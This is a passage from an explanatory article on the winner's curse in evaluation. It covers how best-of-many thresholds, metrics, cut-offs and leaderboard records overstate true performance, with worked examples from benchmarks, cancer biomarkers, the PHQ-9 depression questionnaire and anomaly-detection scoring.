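For the two detectors, s = 0.5 and e = 1.0, so the true gain in the top cell has an expected value of 0.42 points and a standard deviation of s × e / √(s² + e²) = 0.45. The chance that the newer detector is truly ahead there is therefore about 83%. Someone choosing between the two for that setting would be right to pick the newer one, but should expect a gain of about 0.42 points rather than 2.1.

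Picking the highest-scoring setting is the best policy when all settings are measured equally precisely and nothing known beforehand distinguishes them, because shrinkage then leaves their order unchanged. If some measurements are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the order. At a threshold of 0.95 a detector flags few answers, so its precision is estimated from few items and might have a standard error of 2.0 points. If the measured gain in that cell were 3.0 points and s = 0.5, the shrinkage factor would be 0.25 / 4.25 = 0.06. The expected true gain would then be 0.2 points, less than the 0.4 points for the cell with the measured 2.1. The noisiest cells in a grid are the most likely to have the highest scores, even though those scores are the least reliable.

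### Benchmark records are maxima too

A best-of-K result can come from many groups as well as from one group's sweep. The state-of-the-art score on a benchmark is the highest that any team has obtained on the same test items, so it is too high on average even if every team submitted only once and reported its score honestly.

Møllersen and Holsbø calculated the expected best score among 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 3,000 items. It is 91.73%. With 100 classifiers it is still 91.35%, but with 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 items it falls to 90.96%. The size of the test affects the best score more than the number of classifiers does, since the overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of items and grows only slowly with the number of classifiers.

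The inflated record can then make a better classifier look worse. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05% would be better than all 1,000 rivals, but nine times out of ten it would score below the record of 91.73% on the test. A reviewer who compared the two scores would conclude that the new classifier is worse.

Real classifiers are neither independent nor equally good, and both facts reduce the overstatement. Møllersen and Holsbø derived a correlation of 0.36 between classifiers from published results on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and using it lowered the expected record to 91.40%. The expected record was 91.30% when the classifiers were independent but had true accuracies spread evenly from 87.5% to 90%, and 91.01% with both changes. That is still about one point above the best true accuracy. The winning classifier's score would overstate its own true accuracy by more than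 that, because the winner is often not the best classifier.

In a real competition, the best true accuracy has to be estimated from the observed scores. Møllersen and Holsbø did this for three Kaggle competitions. In one, 3,498 teams predicted obesity risk for 13,840 cases, and the winner scored 91.16%. If every team's measured accuracy were its true accuracy, simulated repeats of the competition would produce an average winning score of 91.59%, which is higher than the actual one. The measured scores must therefore be more spread out than the true accuracies. Simulations with the distribution of true accuracies cut off at 90.62% reproduced the actual winning score, so 90.62% is a more plausible estimate of the best true accuracy. It is only about half a point below the winning score, but 1,134 teams, about a third of the field, scored above it.

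The same method can also support a record score. In a competition to recognise diseases in photographs of cassava leaves, with about 15,000 test images, the three best teams scored well above everyone else. The simulation reproduced the winner's 91.32% without any cut, so luck among 3,752 teams does not explain that score.

The third case has the largest correction and the weakest assumptions. The winners of a melanoma competition reached an AUROC of 0.949, and Møllersen and Holsbø estimated that the true state of the art was 0.8975. Fewer than 2% of the images showed a melanoma, and an AUROC that depends on so few positive cases is very noisy. But they treated the teams' errors as independent, which exaggerates the role of luck, and they assumed a particular shape for the scores because they did not have the teams' predictions. The true figure is probably between 0.8975 and 0.949. Møllersen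 and Holsbø do not dispute that the winners deserved to win.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language model leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, on which 173 systems had attempted 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of the tasks, re-ranked the systems on it, and measured how far the new leader's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. After rescaling for sample size, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.90 points too high. Variants of the calculation gave 1.1 to 1.2 points.

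The formula for independent, equally good systems would have given a much larger number, nearly 5 points. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the formula multiplies this by about 2.7 for 173 systems. But most of the 173 are too far behind to win by luck, and those near the top tend to solve the same tasks. Estimating the winner's curse from the number of systems alone will therefore overstate it, perhaps several times over.

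Even 0.90 points is large compared with the usual rise in a record score. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.90. The comparison is rough, because the estimate is for the leaders in early 2026 and earlier records were the best of fewer systems. But the ranking at the top is clearly uncertain. In the resampled leaderboards, the two leaders finished first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place system 26.4%.

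Across the 14 leaderboards, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than one point on seven of them. The two largest values, 3.86 and 3.07, came from benchmarks with 50 tasks each. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks, just as halving a standard error does.

Xu and colleagues also checked the effect directly by splitting each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, finding the leader on one half and scoring it again on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the leader's first score was off by 2.38 points on average, and subtracting the estimated overstatement reduced this to 0.73. Halving a benchmark makes the overstatement about 1.4 times as large, so 2.38 is too high for the full benchmarks. But their estimates cover only the luck of which tasks are in the test, and leave out variation between runs of the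 same system and the effect of teams trying many versions and submitting the best.

### Errors that fresh data repeat

So far, all of the overstatement has come from luck in the sample, which does not repeat on new items. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the curse can also arise from errors that do repeat. It studies a common method in which analysts train a model on past data to predict the result of each possible decision, let an optimiser choose the decisions with the best predictions, and then use a model to estimate how much those decisions would have improved results. Of 55 such papers it found in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024, 53 evaluated their decisions with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

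Some of the papers defend the practice by showing that the model is accurate on new data, gives stable results when retrained, and predicts probabilities that match the observed frequencies. A few use a separate model, trained on separate data, for the evaluation. Bastani and colleagues proved that all these conditions can hold even when the promised improvement does not exist.

One of their examples can be worked through with numbers. Suppose that the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.98, and then falls steeply to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. Analysts fit a straight line through the origin to unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses. The line is typically off by only about 8, but at the maximum dose it predicts a benefit of 99. The optimiser therefore chooses that dose, where the true benefit is 0. A line fitted to a second such dataset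 would be identical, so it would also predict 99 and would not reveal the error. The model is accurate on average because its large errors are confined to a small range of doses, but the optimiser chooses a dose in that range.

A more flexible model would avoid this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues constructed another example in which the model can represent the truth exactly. There the error comes from regularisation, the standard practice of restraining a model's estimates where data are scarce.

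They also tested the practice in a simulation of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and 43 locations, and built the simulation so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. The usual evaluation still showed stable gains of around 60%, within the 22 to 75% range of the published studies. The size of the false gain varied with the type of model. The published gains could be real, but the simulation shows that the method would have produced large gains even if they were not. After seeing the criticism, one of the original teams sought stronger evidence for its gains by producing new estimates that do not depend on a model's predictions.

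The two detectors avoid this trap if someone has checked directly whether each answer is right. Bastani and colleagues accept that the usual remedies work when researchers choose among a limited number of options and can measure the average result of each one without bias, as they can with 40 cells. But if another language model marks the answers and makes systematic mistakes that favour the newer detector, a thousand fresh answers marked by the same model would show the same false advantage.

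## Choosing a threshold on the data that measure it

The overstatement of 2.2 points for the best of 40 equally good cells is a worst case, because the cells in a sweep share much of their random error. If chance makes the newer detector look better at a threshold of 0.70, it will usually do so at 0.75 as well. Medical researchers have searched for the best cut-off on blood tests and questionnaires for decades, and they have measured how much of the overstatement remains.

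### Why neighbouring thresholds err together

Raising a detector's threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 removes the flags from answers it scored between those two values and leaves its other decisions unchanged. Each removed flag lowers the number of correct decisions by one if the language model's answer was wrong, because the detector now misses an error, and raises it by one if the answer was right, because the flag was needless. As the threshold rises, the number of correct decisions goes up or down by one at a time, much like a random walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended. The gain is the difference between two such counts, one for each detector, so its noise moves in a similar way.

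Suppose each detector scores 90 of the 1,000 answers between 0.70 and 0.75, and 60 of those answers are the same for both. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 removes both detectors' flags on the 60 shared answers, so they don't change the gain. The gain can change only on the 30 answers where just the older detector drops its flag and the 30 where just the newer one does. If each of these 60 changes is equally likely to raise or lower the gain, the typical net change is √60, or about 8 answers, which is 0.8 points.

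The correlation between the two gains follows from the rule that the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. In squared percentage points, each gain has a variance of 1.0 and the change has a variance of 0.6, so 0.6 = 1.0 + 1.0 − 2 × covariance. The covariance is therefore 0.7, which is also the correlation because both gains have a variance of 1.0.

The difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for independent settings. Reporting the better of two neighbouring thresholds therefore overstates the gain by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.56 for independent settings.

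For all ten thresholds, the overstatement lies between 0.8 and 1.5 points. It would be 1.5 points if the ten errors were independent. If every pair were as strongly correlated as neighbours are, each error would be the sum of a part common to all ten, with a variance of 0.7, and a separate part, with a variance of 0.3. The common part shifts all ten gains equally, so it doesn't affect which is largest. The separate parts have a standard deviation of √0.3 = 0.55 points, so the largest of the ten averages 1.54 × 0.55 = 0.8 points. The true overstatement is higher because distant thresholds have less in common than neighbours. Three independent settings would also give about 0.8 points, so the ten thresholds are equivalent to between three and ten independent trials.

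The accuracy gain is zero at both ends of the scale, because both detectors flag everything when the threshold is below every score and nothing when it is above every score. The noise is therefore a random walk that starts and ends at zero. With very many tiny steps, such a walk is called a Brownian bridge.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) arrives at the same process from a different problem, checking whether a forecaster's stated uncertainty is right. About 95% of outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 95% intervals, 85% inside the 85% intervals, and so on down to 5%. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Because all ten checks use the same outcomes, the actual rate is a little lower, but still far above 5%. Adding more levels in between leads to the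 Brownian bridge.

### The minimum P-value method

Cancer researchers often want to know whether a tumour marker, a substance or property they can measure in a patient's blood or tumour, predicts how long the patient will live. The marker is a number, and many researchers turn it into "high" and "low" by looking for the cut-off that separates the two groups best. In a letter to the *British Journal of Cancer*, Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, described the usual procedure, the minimum P-value method:

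1. The researchers take each observed value of the marker in turn as a cut-off and divide the patients into those above and those below it.
2. For each division they run a log-rank test, which compares the survival of the two groups, and note the P-value.
3. They call the cut-off with the lowest P-value "optimal", draw survival curves for the two groups it creates, and publish that P-value.
4. In most cases they then enter the high/low variable into a Cox regression, a model that estimates the effects of several risk factors at once.

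With this method, a marker unrelated to survival appears significant around 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. To keep the rate at 5%, researchers would have to require a minimum P-value no higher than about 0.002. The fourth step adds to the problem because it compares a marker with an optimised cut-off against established risk factors whose cut-offs nobody has optimised. The marker often looks stronger than they do, and so appears to be an independent predictor.

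The correction compares the best result with what the best result would look like if the marker were useless. Statisticians call the largest test statistic over all cut-offs a maximally selected statistic, and they have worked out its distribution when there is no effect. For a sweep that leaves out the lowest and highest 10% of marker values, the best cut-off has to lie 3.05 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96. Altman and three colleagues published a shortcut in 1994 that needs only the reported P-value, and Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, write it out:

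corrected P = −1.63 × P × (1 + 2.35 × ln P)

It works for P-values between 0.0001 and 0.1. A reported P of 0.0028, for example, has a natural logarithm of −5.88, which makes the bracket −12.8 and the corrected P about 0.06. Altman looked through a few recent issues of the journal, found three studies that had used the method or probably had, and corrected the results of two of them:

| Cancer | Marker | Published P | Corrected P |
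|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | MIB1, a marker of cell division | 0.0224 | 0.29 |
| Breast | S-phase fraction, the share of tumour cells copying their DNA | 0.0028 | 0.06 |
| Melanoma | S100, a protein in the blood | below 0.001 | below 0.025 |

In the breast cancer study, the S-phase fraction had been the only significant variable in the Cox regression, and the researchers had called it the strongest predictor. The melanoma result is still significant after the correction, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

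Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, tested the method on data with no real effect. They randomly reassigned the measured S-phase fractions of 109 breast cancer patients among those patients, which removes any connection with survival, and then searched for the best cut-off. Over 100 reassignments, the search gave a significant result 44 times before correction and 5 times after it, which is the intended rate. In a larger simulation, with 1,000 artificial datasets of 100 patients each, the rates were 43.2% before correction and 6.7% after it.

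These simulations can also be used to estimate how many independent tests a sweep is equivalent to. *Fractal Characterizations of MAX Statistical Distribution in Genetic Association Studies* (2009), a paper on picking the best of several genetic tests, uses an effective number of tests, the value of d for which 1 − (1 − p)^d equals the true false-positive rate. A rate of 43.2% at p = 0.05 gives d = ln(0.568) / ln(0.95), or about 11. With 100 patients and the outer tenths left out, the search covered about 80 cut-offs. Eighty independent tests would have produced a false positive 98% of the time.

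The effective number also rises as the test becomes stricter. At a P-value of 0.002, where the true rate is about 5%, the same formula gives roughly 25. Two correlated results are often both fairly high but much less often both extreme, so neighbouring cut-offs behave more like separate trials under a stricter test.

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *BOSS*, give the correlation between the results at two cut-offs directly. If m₁ patients lie above the stricter cut-off and m₂ above the looser one, out of n in total, the correlation is

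√( m₁(n − m₂) / (m₂(n − m₁)) )

With 100 patients, the results at cut-offs that leave 45 and 50 patients in the high group have a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is 0.65 for 30 and 50 patients and 0.11 for 10 and 90. Results at the two ends of the range are almost unrelated, so the effective number is well above one even though neighbouring cut-offs differ by a single patient. Lan and colleagues use these correlations to calculate the false-positive rate for a particular set of cut-offs, which takes far less computing than estimating it by reshuffling the data many times.

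The correction greatly reduces power. When Holländer and colleagues simulated a real effect, in which patients above the cut-off had 1.65 times the risk, the uncorrected search gave a significant result in 90.8% of datasets and the corrected search in only 44.9%. But the uncorrected search also gave a significant result in 43.2% of datasets with no effect, so a significant result from it is weak evidence of a real effect.

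The size of the effect and its confidence interval need correcting too. In the real data on the 109 patients, the best cut-off was an S-phase fraction of 10.7%. Patients above it appeared to have 2.37 times the risk of recurrence, a second cancer or death, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 4.43 and a P-value of 0.007. The corrected P-value was 0.123. To correct the interval, Holländer and colleagues shrank the estimate and used the bootstrap, repeating the whole cut-off search in each resampled set of patients. The relative risk fell to 2.10 and the interval widened to between 0.74 and 5.97, which includes 1, meaning no effect. An ordinary bootstrap that kept the cut-off at 10.7% would have left out the variation from choosing it.

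Researchers still use the method. *SDK1 as an Independent Prognostic Biomarker in Primary Glioma*, a study of a gene in brain tumours, chose the best cut-off separately in each of two groups of patients. This classed 30.0% of one group and 11.2% of the other as high-risk, a difference the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. In the second group, they also tested a cut-off that did not depend on survival, the top 30% of values. The high-risk patients then had 2.33 times the death rate of the others (P ≈ 0.0000002), which is much better evidence than the optimised result.

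### The same gene in three groups of patients

Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026), in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, used the minimum P-value method on purpose, to see whether it could produce a positive result. Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer. Earlier laboratory work had linked the gene TMEM164 to resistance to radiotherapy, and the supporting evidence from patients came from one database, divided into high and low at an unstated threshold. Donnini and colleagues measured the gene's activity in three independent groups of patients and searched for the best cut-off in each:

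| Patient group | Patients | Position of the best cut-off | Death rate, high relative to low | P before correction | P after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGGA-693 | 104 | near the median | 1.83 | 0.0041 | 0.094 |
| CGGA-325 | 73 | 67th percentile | 1.79 | 0.0295 | 0.498 |
| TCGA | 153 | 25th percentile | 0.71 | 0.0825 | 0.700 |

A researcher who had only the first group could have reported that high activity of the gene raises the death rate by 83%, with a P-value of 0.0041. In the largest group, high activity appeared to protect patients. The best cut-off was different in each group.

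When Donnini and colleagues analysed the gene's activity as a continuous number, without a cut-off, they found no significant association with survival in any of the three groups. Combining the groups gave a relative death rate of 1.11 for each standard deviation of activity, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.61. That rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

Searching many cut-offs matters much less when the effect is strong. Vanniyasingam, Rodseth and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days*, tried 303 cut-offs for BNP, a hormone that the heart muscle releases under strain, in patients about to have surgery on blood vessels. The best one, 115.57 picograms per millilitre, had a test statistic equivalent to about 9.4 standard errors. Noise alone would be very unlikely to produce a peak that high, so correcting for the search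 made no practical difference. A different method had earlier chosen 116, but both analyses drew on the same collection of patients, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. For a related hormone, with data on only 218 patients, the two methods chose 241.7 and 277.5.

### A depression questionnaire with 44,503 participants

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), Levis, Bhandari and colleagues used real patient data to measure how much an optimised cut-off overstates accuracy. The questionnaire, known as the PHQ-9, has nine questions and is scored from 0 to 27. Doctors usually treat a score of 10 or more as a positive result and follow it up with an interview. Researchers who evaluate the PHQ-9 report its sensitivity, which is the same as recall, and its specificity, the share of people without depression whom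 it does not flag. Many choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

The team combined 100 earlier studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated this collection as the whole population. In it, the best cut-off was 8 or more, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. (Levis and colleagues don't recommend 8 for clinical use, since they pooled studies that had diagnosed depression in different ways.) They then imitated the typical small study. They drew 1,000 random samples of 100 participants, found the best cut-off in each sample, and compared the accuracy there with the population's accuracy at 8. They did the same with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000, and repeated every calculation with the cut-off fixed at 8 in advance. The figures below are average errors in percentage points:

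| Participants per sample | Sensitivity, best cut-off in the sample | Specificity, best cut-off in the sample | Sensitivity, cut-off fixed at 8 | Specificity, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The fixed cut-off had almost no bias at any sample size, so the errors in the first two columns come from the choice of cut-off. The error is much larger for sensitivity than for specificity because only about one in ten participants had depression. In a sample of 100, each person with depression accounts for about ten percentage points of sensitivity, so detecting one more by chance is enough to make a cut-off look best.

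These errors probably understate the problem for a researcher who recommends the cut-off found in the sample. Levis and colleagues compared each result with the population's accuracy at 8, the cut-off where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. Any other cut-off has a lower true sum, so the reported sum exceeds that cut-off's true sum by at least 7.0 points in samples of 100 and at least 1.2 points in samples of 1,000. The standard error falls by a factor of about three between these two sizes. The overstatement shrinks faster because the real differences between cut-offs outweigh the noise in larger samples.

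In samples of 100, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% were 8. In samples of 1,000, they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% were 8. An earlier study of 13,255 participants used the same design for another depression questionnaire, the EPDS, and found a similar pattern. Its sensitivity estimates were too high by 7 points in samples of 100 and by 1 point in samples of 1,000.

Published studies of the PHQ-9 are closer in size to the small samples. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires with a median of 194 participants, about 20 of them with depression. In 76% of these studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for the population they had studied. The simulated studies differed just as much when they all drew from a single population, so such differences need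 not come from the characteristics of the patients, which is how many researchers explain them.

Researchers who evaluate AI classifiers also tune thresholds, and the same bias arises if they compute the published score on the items they used for tuning. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared hate speech detectors, running each one at the threshold that gave it the highest F1. Some detectors kept nearly the same F1 over a wide range of thresholds, while others did well only in a narrow one. Each F1 is somewhat too high if it was computed on the same posts used to choose the threshold. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) used separate images for tuning and testing. It tried 99 thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.99, on the tuning images and fixed the best one before running the detectors on the test images.

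### Publishing only the cut-offs that did well

A researcher who tests a questionnaire at twenty cut-offs but publishes only the best two or three also distorts later meta-analyses. Levis and colleagues call this selective cut-off reporting. Suppose that in one sample the PHQ-9 happens to miss many people with depression at the standard cut-off of 10. The researchers will find that a lower cut-off works better and publish that one. In another sample, where the PHQ-9 happens to catch nearly everyone with depression at 10, a higher cut-off will look better because it reduces false alarms while missing few more people with depression.

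The published results for a cut-off of 12 therefore come mostly from samples in which the questionnaire was unusually sensitive, and those for a cut-off of 8 from samples in which it was unusually insensitive. A meta-analysis that pools these results will overstate the sensitivity at 12 and understate it at 8. The pooled sensitivity may even rise with the cut-off, although a stricter cut-off cannot raise it within any one group of people.

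The size of the distortion depends on how many studies leave a cut-off out. *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2017), a collection of conference abstracts, includes an earlier analysis of the PHQ-9 by some of the same researchers. Of 13 studies, 11 had published results for the standard cut-off of 10, but only three to six had for each of the others. At those other cut-offs, the sensitivity pooled from published results was off by 5 to 15% compared with the sensitivity from the participants' full data. Most researchers report a widely accepted standard cut-off whether or not it did well, which protects the results at that cut-off from the bias.

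Results are even harder to combine when each study optimises its own cut-off. Altman points to a meta-analysis of 11 studies on cathepsin D, an enzyme in breast tumours, in which the cut-offs ranged from 24 to 78 picomoles per milligram. The estimated risk varied remarkably from study to study, and Altman suspected that the minimum P-value method was partly responsible. For the S-phase fraction, Holländer and colleagues report 19 different cut-offs in the literature, some used only because they gave the best result in one dataset.

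Levis and colleagues recommend publishing the accuracy at every possible cut-off. When earlier studies have not done this, researchers doing a meta-analysis can ask for each participant's original data and calculate the missing results, or they can estimate those results with a statistical model (Levis, Rücker and colleagues, *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy in the context of incomplete reporting*). Using a model takes fewer resources, but it relies on assumptions about results that went unpublished partly because they were poor.

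The same applies to the two detectors. If several teams compared them on different sets of answers and each published only its best threshold, nobody could work out the average gain at 0.70, because only the teams whose best threshold was 0.70 would report it. If every team published all ten gains, a reader could average the gains at 0.70 across all the teams.

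## Choosing the metric as well as the threshold

The researchers computed four metrics instead of one, which accounts for 30 of the 40 cells in their grid. A fifth metric would bring the total to 50, and scoring every metric in two versions would double it. The number of cells overstates how much chance can inflate the best result, though, because metrics computed from the same decisions share much of their error.

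### Four metrics from two counts

Both detectors check the same 600 wrong and 400 right answers, so at a given threshold they can differ only in how many wrong answers and how many right answers they flag. At 0.70 the older detector flags 420 wrong answers and 80 right ones, and the newer one flags 431 and 70. All four gains follow from these differences of +11 and −10. The accuracy gain uses both, (11 + 10) / 1,000 = 2.1 points, while the recall gain uses only the wrong answers, 11 / 600 = 1.8 points. The precision gain depends mostly on the number of right answers flagged, and the F1 gain depends on both counts.

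Suppose that 61 of the 101 answers on which the detectors differ are wrong answers and 40 are right ones, and that luck alone decides which detector handles each one correctly. The two counts then vary independently, because they concern different answers, and their differences have standard deviations of √61 and √40 items. Each gain is roughly a weighted sum of the two. For accuracy and recall the covariance is 61, so the correlation is 61 / (√101 × √61) = 0.78. The other pairs follow in the same way:

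| Correlation between gains | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| F1 | | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Recall | | | 0.23 |

Accuracy and F1 are almost the same measurement here, so reporting the better of the two overstates the gain very little. Precision and recall are nearly unrelated. Reporting the best of the four metrics overstates the gain by about 0.6 points on average. The best of four independent settings would overstate it by 1.0 points and the best of two by 0.56, so choosing among the four metrics has about the same effect as choosing between two independent settings.

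Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, got a similar answer by simulation. They generated experiments with two groups of 20 people and no real difference between the groups. Their imaginary researcher records two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, such as how much people like a product and how much they would pay for it. The researcher tests each outcome and their average, and reports whichever test is significant. In 15,000 simulated samples, at least one of the three tests was significant 9.5% of the time, about the rate for two independent tests, against the intended 5%.

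Other kinds of flexibility raised the false-positive rate by similar amounts. Adding ten more people per group when the first test was not significant gave false positives 7.7% of the time, optionally adjusting for gender gave 11.7%, and optionally dropping one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms would find something significant in 60.7% of experiments with no effect. To show this with real people, the team had students listen either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

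Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) wrote in *False-Positive Citations* that they had known many researchers, themselves included, who dropped outcomes to reach significance. People knew this was wrong, but thought it about as bad as jaywalking.

### One analysis, many possible analyses

A researcher who computes only one metric can have the same problem. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes researchers who run a single, reasonable test but choose it after seeing the data, and would have chosen a different one had the data been different. Gelman and Loken think this is much more common than trying many tests and reporting the best. It is also harder to notice, because the researchers can truthfully say they ran only one test.

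Gelman and Loken discuss a study linking men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. A questionnaire scale from the Danish part of the study gave no significant result for the American participants. The researchers removed two items they found to be unreliable in the United States, and the result became significant. For Argentina they used a different subset of the items. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the researchers would have had less reason to look for unreliable items if the full scale had given a significant result.

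Suppose a team comparing the two detectors first looks at how many answers each one flags. If the newer one flags more, the team decides that catching errors matters most and tests recall. If it flags fewer, the team decides that avoiding needless flags matters most and tests precision. Either choice is easy to defend, and the team runs only one test. If the detectors are equally good, a test on a metric fixed beforehand shows a significant gain for the newer one 2.5% of the time. This team would find one about 4.7% of the time.

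Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to judge researchers by analyses they never ran, because a p-value already depends on data that never occurred. It counts results more extreme than the one observed, so anyone who uses p-values has to consider what the researchers would have done with those other data. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is small when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. A gain of 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.0 does not meet these conditions.

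### Best-F1

In time-series anomaly detection, a standard way to evaluate detectors includes a search over thresholds. The data are measurements over time, such as a web server's traffic or readings from a spacecraft, and experts have labelled the stretches in which something went wrong. A detector scores every moment and flags some of them as alerts. Under the Best-F1 protocol, researchers compute F1 on the labelled test data at every possible threshold and report the maximum. A series of 300,000 minutes has up to 300,001 thresholds that give different sets of alerts.

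*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018), which introduced the Donut detector, offers a serious defence of the protocol. It describes the best F-score as the best possible performance of a model on a particular test set. The researchers preferred this to an average over thresholds because they valued "an excellent F-score at a certain threshold" more than fairly good scores at most thresholds.

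Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) argue more fully in *Navigating the Metric Maze* that a comparison of detectors should not depend on the rule for setting the threshold, because any detector can work with any rule. A common rule sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the average score. If one version of a detector scores by squared error and another by its square root, both rank every moment identically, but this rule can give them different alerts and different F1 scores, while their best-F1 is the same.

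But an operator has no test labels and must set the threshold before knowing which alerts are right, so the Best-F1 score is an upper limit that the detector will usually fall short of in practice. Sørbø and Ruocco also point out that when a threshold rule suits one detector particularly well, it makes more sense to test the two together. Leaving threshold rules out of comparisons may also have led researchers to neglect them. In their survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe thresholds that adapt to changing conditions as substantially underexplored.

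A difference between two Best-F1 scores is less biased than the gain in the invented paper. Best-F1 scores each detector at its own best threshold. If the two detectors are about equally noisy, both maxima are too high by a similar amount, and most of the excess cancels in the subtraction. The researchers with 40 cells instead picked the cell with the widest gap between the detectors, so nothing cancels in their gain. The excess also doesn't cancel if a team tries twenty versions of its own detector and runs the rival once.

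The protocol is still in use. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Undetectable*, chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on their evaluation data, although their headline gain is in an area under a curve, which does not depend on that threshold. Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, warn that this score, called Best-F1, can reward overfitting and hide how well a detector finds whole events. They found that a simple linear regression on recent values matched or beat the leading neural detectors.

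### Point adjustment and random scores

The Donut researchers also changed how alerts are counted. They argued that operators do not need an alert for every minute of a fault, because one alert will make them look if it does not come too late. With point adjustment, a detector that flags any moment in an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch. Moments outside these stretches are scored as usual.

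Their illustration has ten moments, six of them anomalous, in two stretches of three. The detector raises four alerts, two inside the first stretch and two outside both. Counted moment by moment, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/6, so F1 is 0.40. After adjustment, all three moments in the first stretch count as correct alerts, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/6, and F1 rises to 0.55. The increase is modest here but grows with the length of the stretch.

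Suppose a detector gives each minute of data a uniformly random score between 0 and 1 and flags scores above 0.99. In 10,000 minutes with one 500-minute anomaly, it will flag about 95 of the 9,500 normal minutes and five of the anomalous ones. Counted minute by minute, precision is 5%, recall is 1% and F1 is under 2%. If the metric instead counts the whole anomaly as detected when any of its minutes is flagged, the detector almost always gets credit for all 500, because the chance of missing every one is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. Recall is then 100%, precision is about 500 / 595 = 84% and F1 is about 91%.

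The table divides the same 500 anomalous minutes into stretches of different lengths and uses the random detector's best threshold for each length. The F1 scores come from the average counts.

| Length of each stretch | Number of stretches | Best threshold | F1 after point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 500 | 0 (flag everything) | 9.5% |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 0.91 | 37% |
| 100 minutes | 5 | 0.98 | 77% |
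| 500 minutes | 1 | 0.993 | 92% |

Without adjustment, the random detector can't do better than 9.5% in any row, which it gets by flagging everything.

Kim, Choi and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022). Anomalous stretches in the usual benchmarks generally last from 100 to 5,000 time steps, and they showed mathematically that random scores can reach an adjusted F1 close to 1 on stretches this long. They also compared random scores with seven published detectors on five benchmarks. According to the summary in *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), the random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most of the datasets and the lowest plain F1.

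Kim and colleagues found that on plain F1, too, the published detectors did only about as well as a neural network with random, untrained weights. Such a network outputs values near zero, so its error is about the size of the input, which is large at the sudden spikes that make up many of the anomalies in these datasets. They proposed the untrained network as a baseline that any new method should beat.

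Sørbø and Ruocco attribute the inflated scores to precision. If one alert falls inside a long anomaly and another falls outside it, the operator has found the anomaly, which justifies a recall of 1, but half the alerts are false. Adjustment counts the one correct alert as hundreds, which makes precision almost perfect. In their example of this kind, adjustment raises F1 from 0.17 to 0.95. They recommend computing precision before the adjustment. For the random detector at a threshold of 0.99, precision is then 5% and recall is 100%, and F1 falls from 91% to 9.5%.

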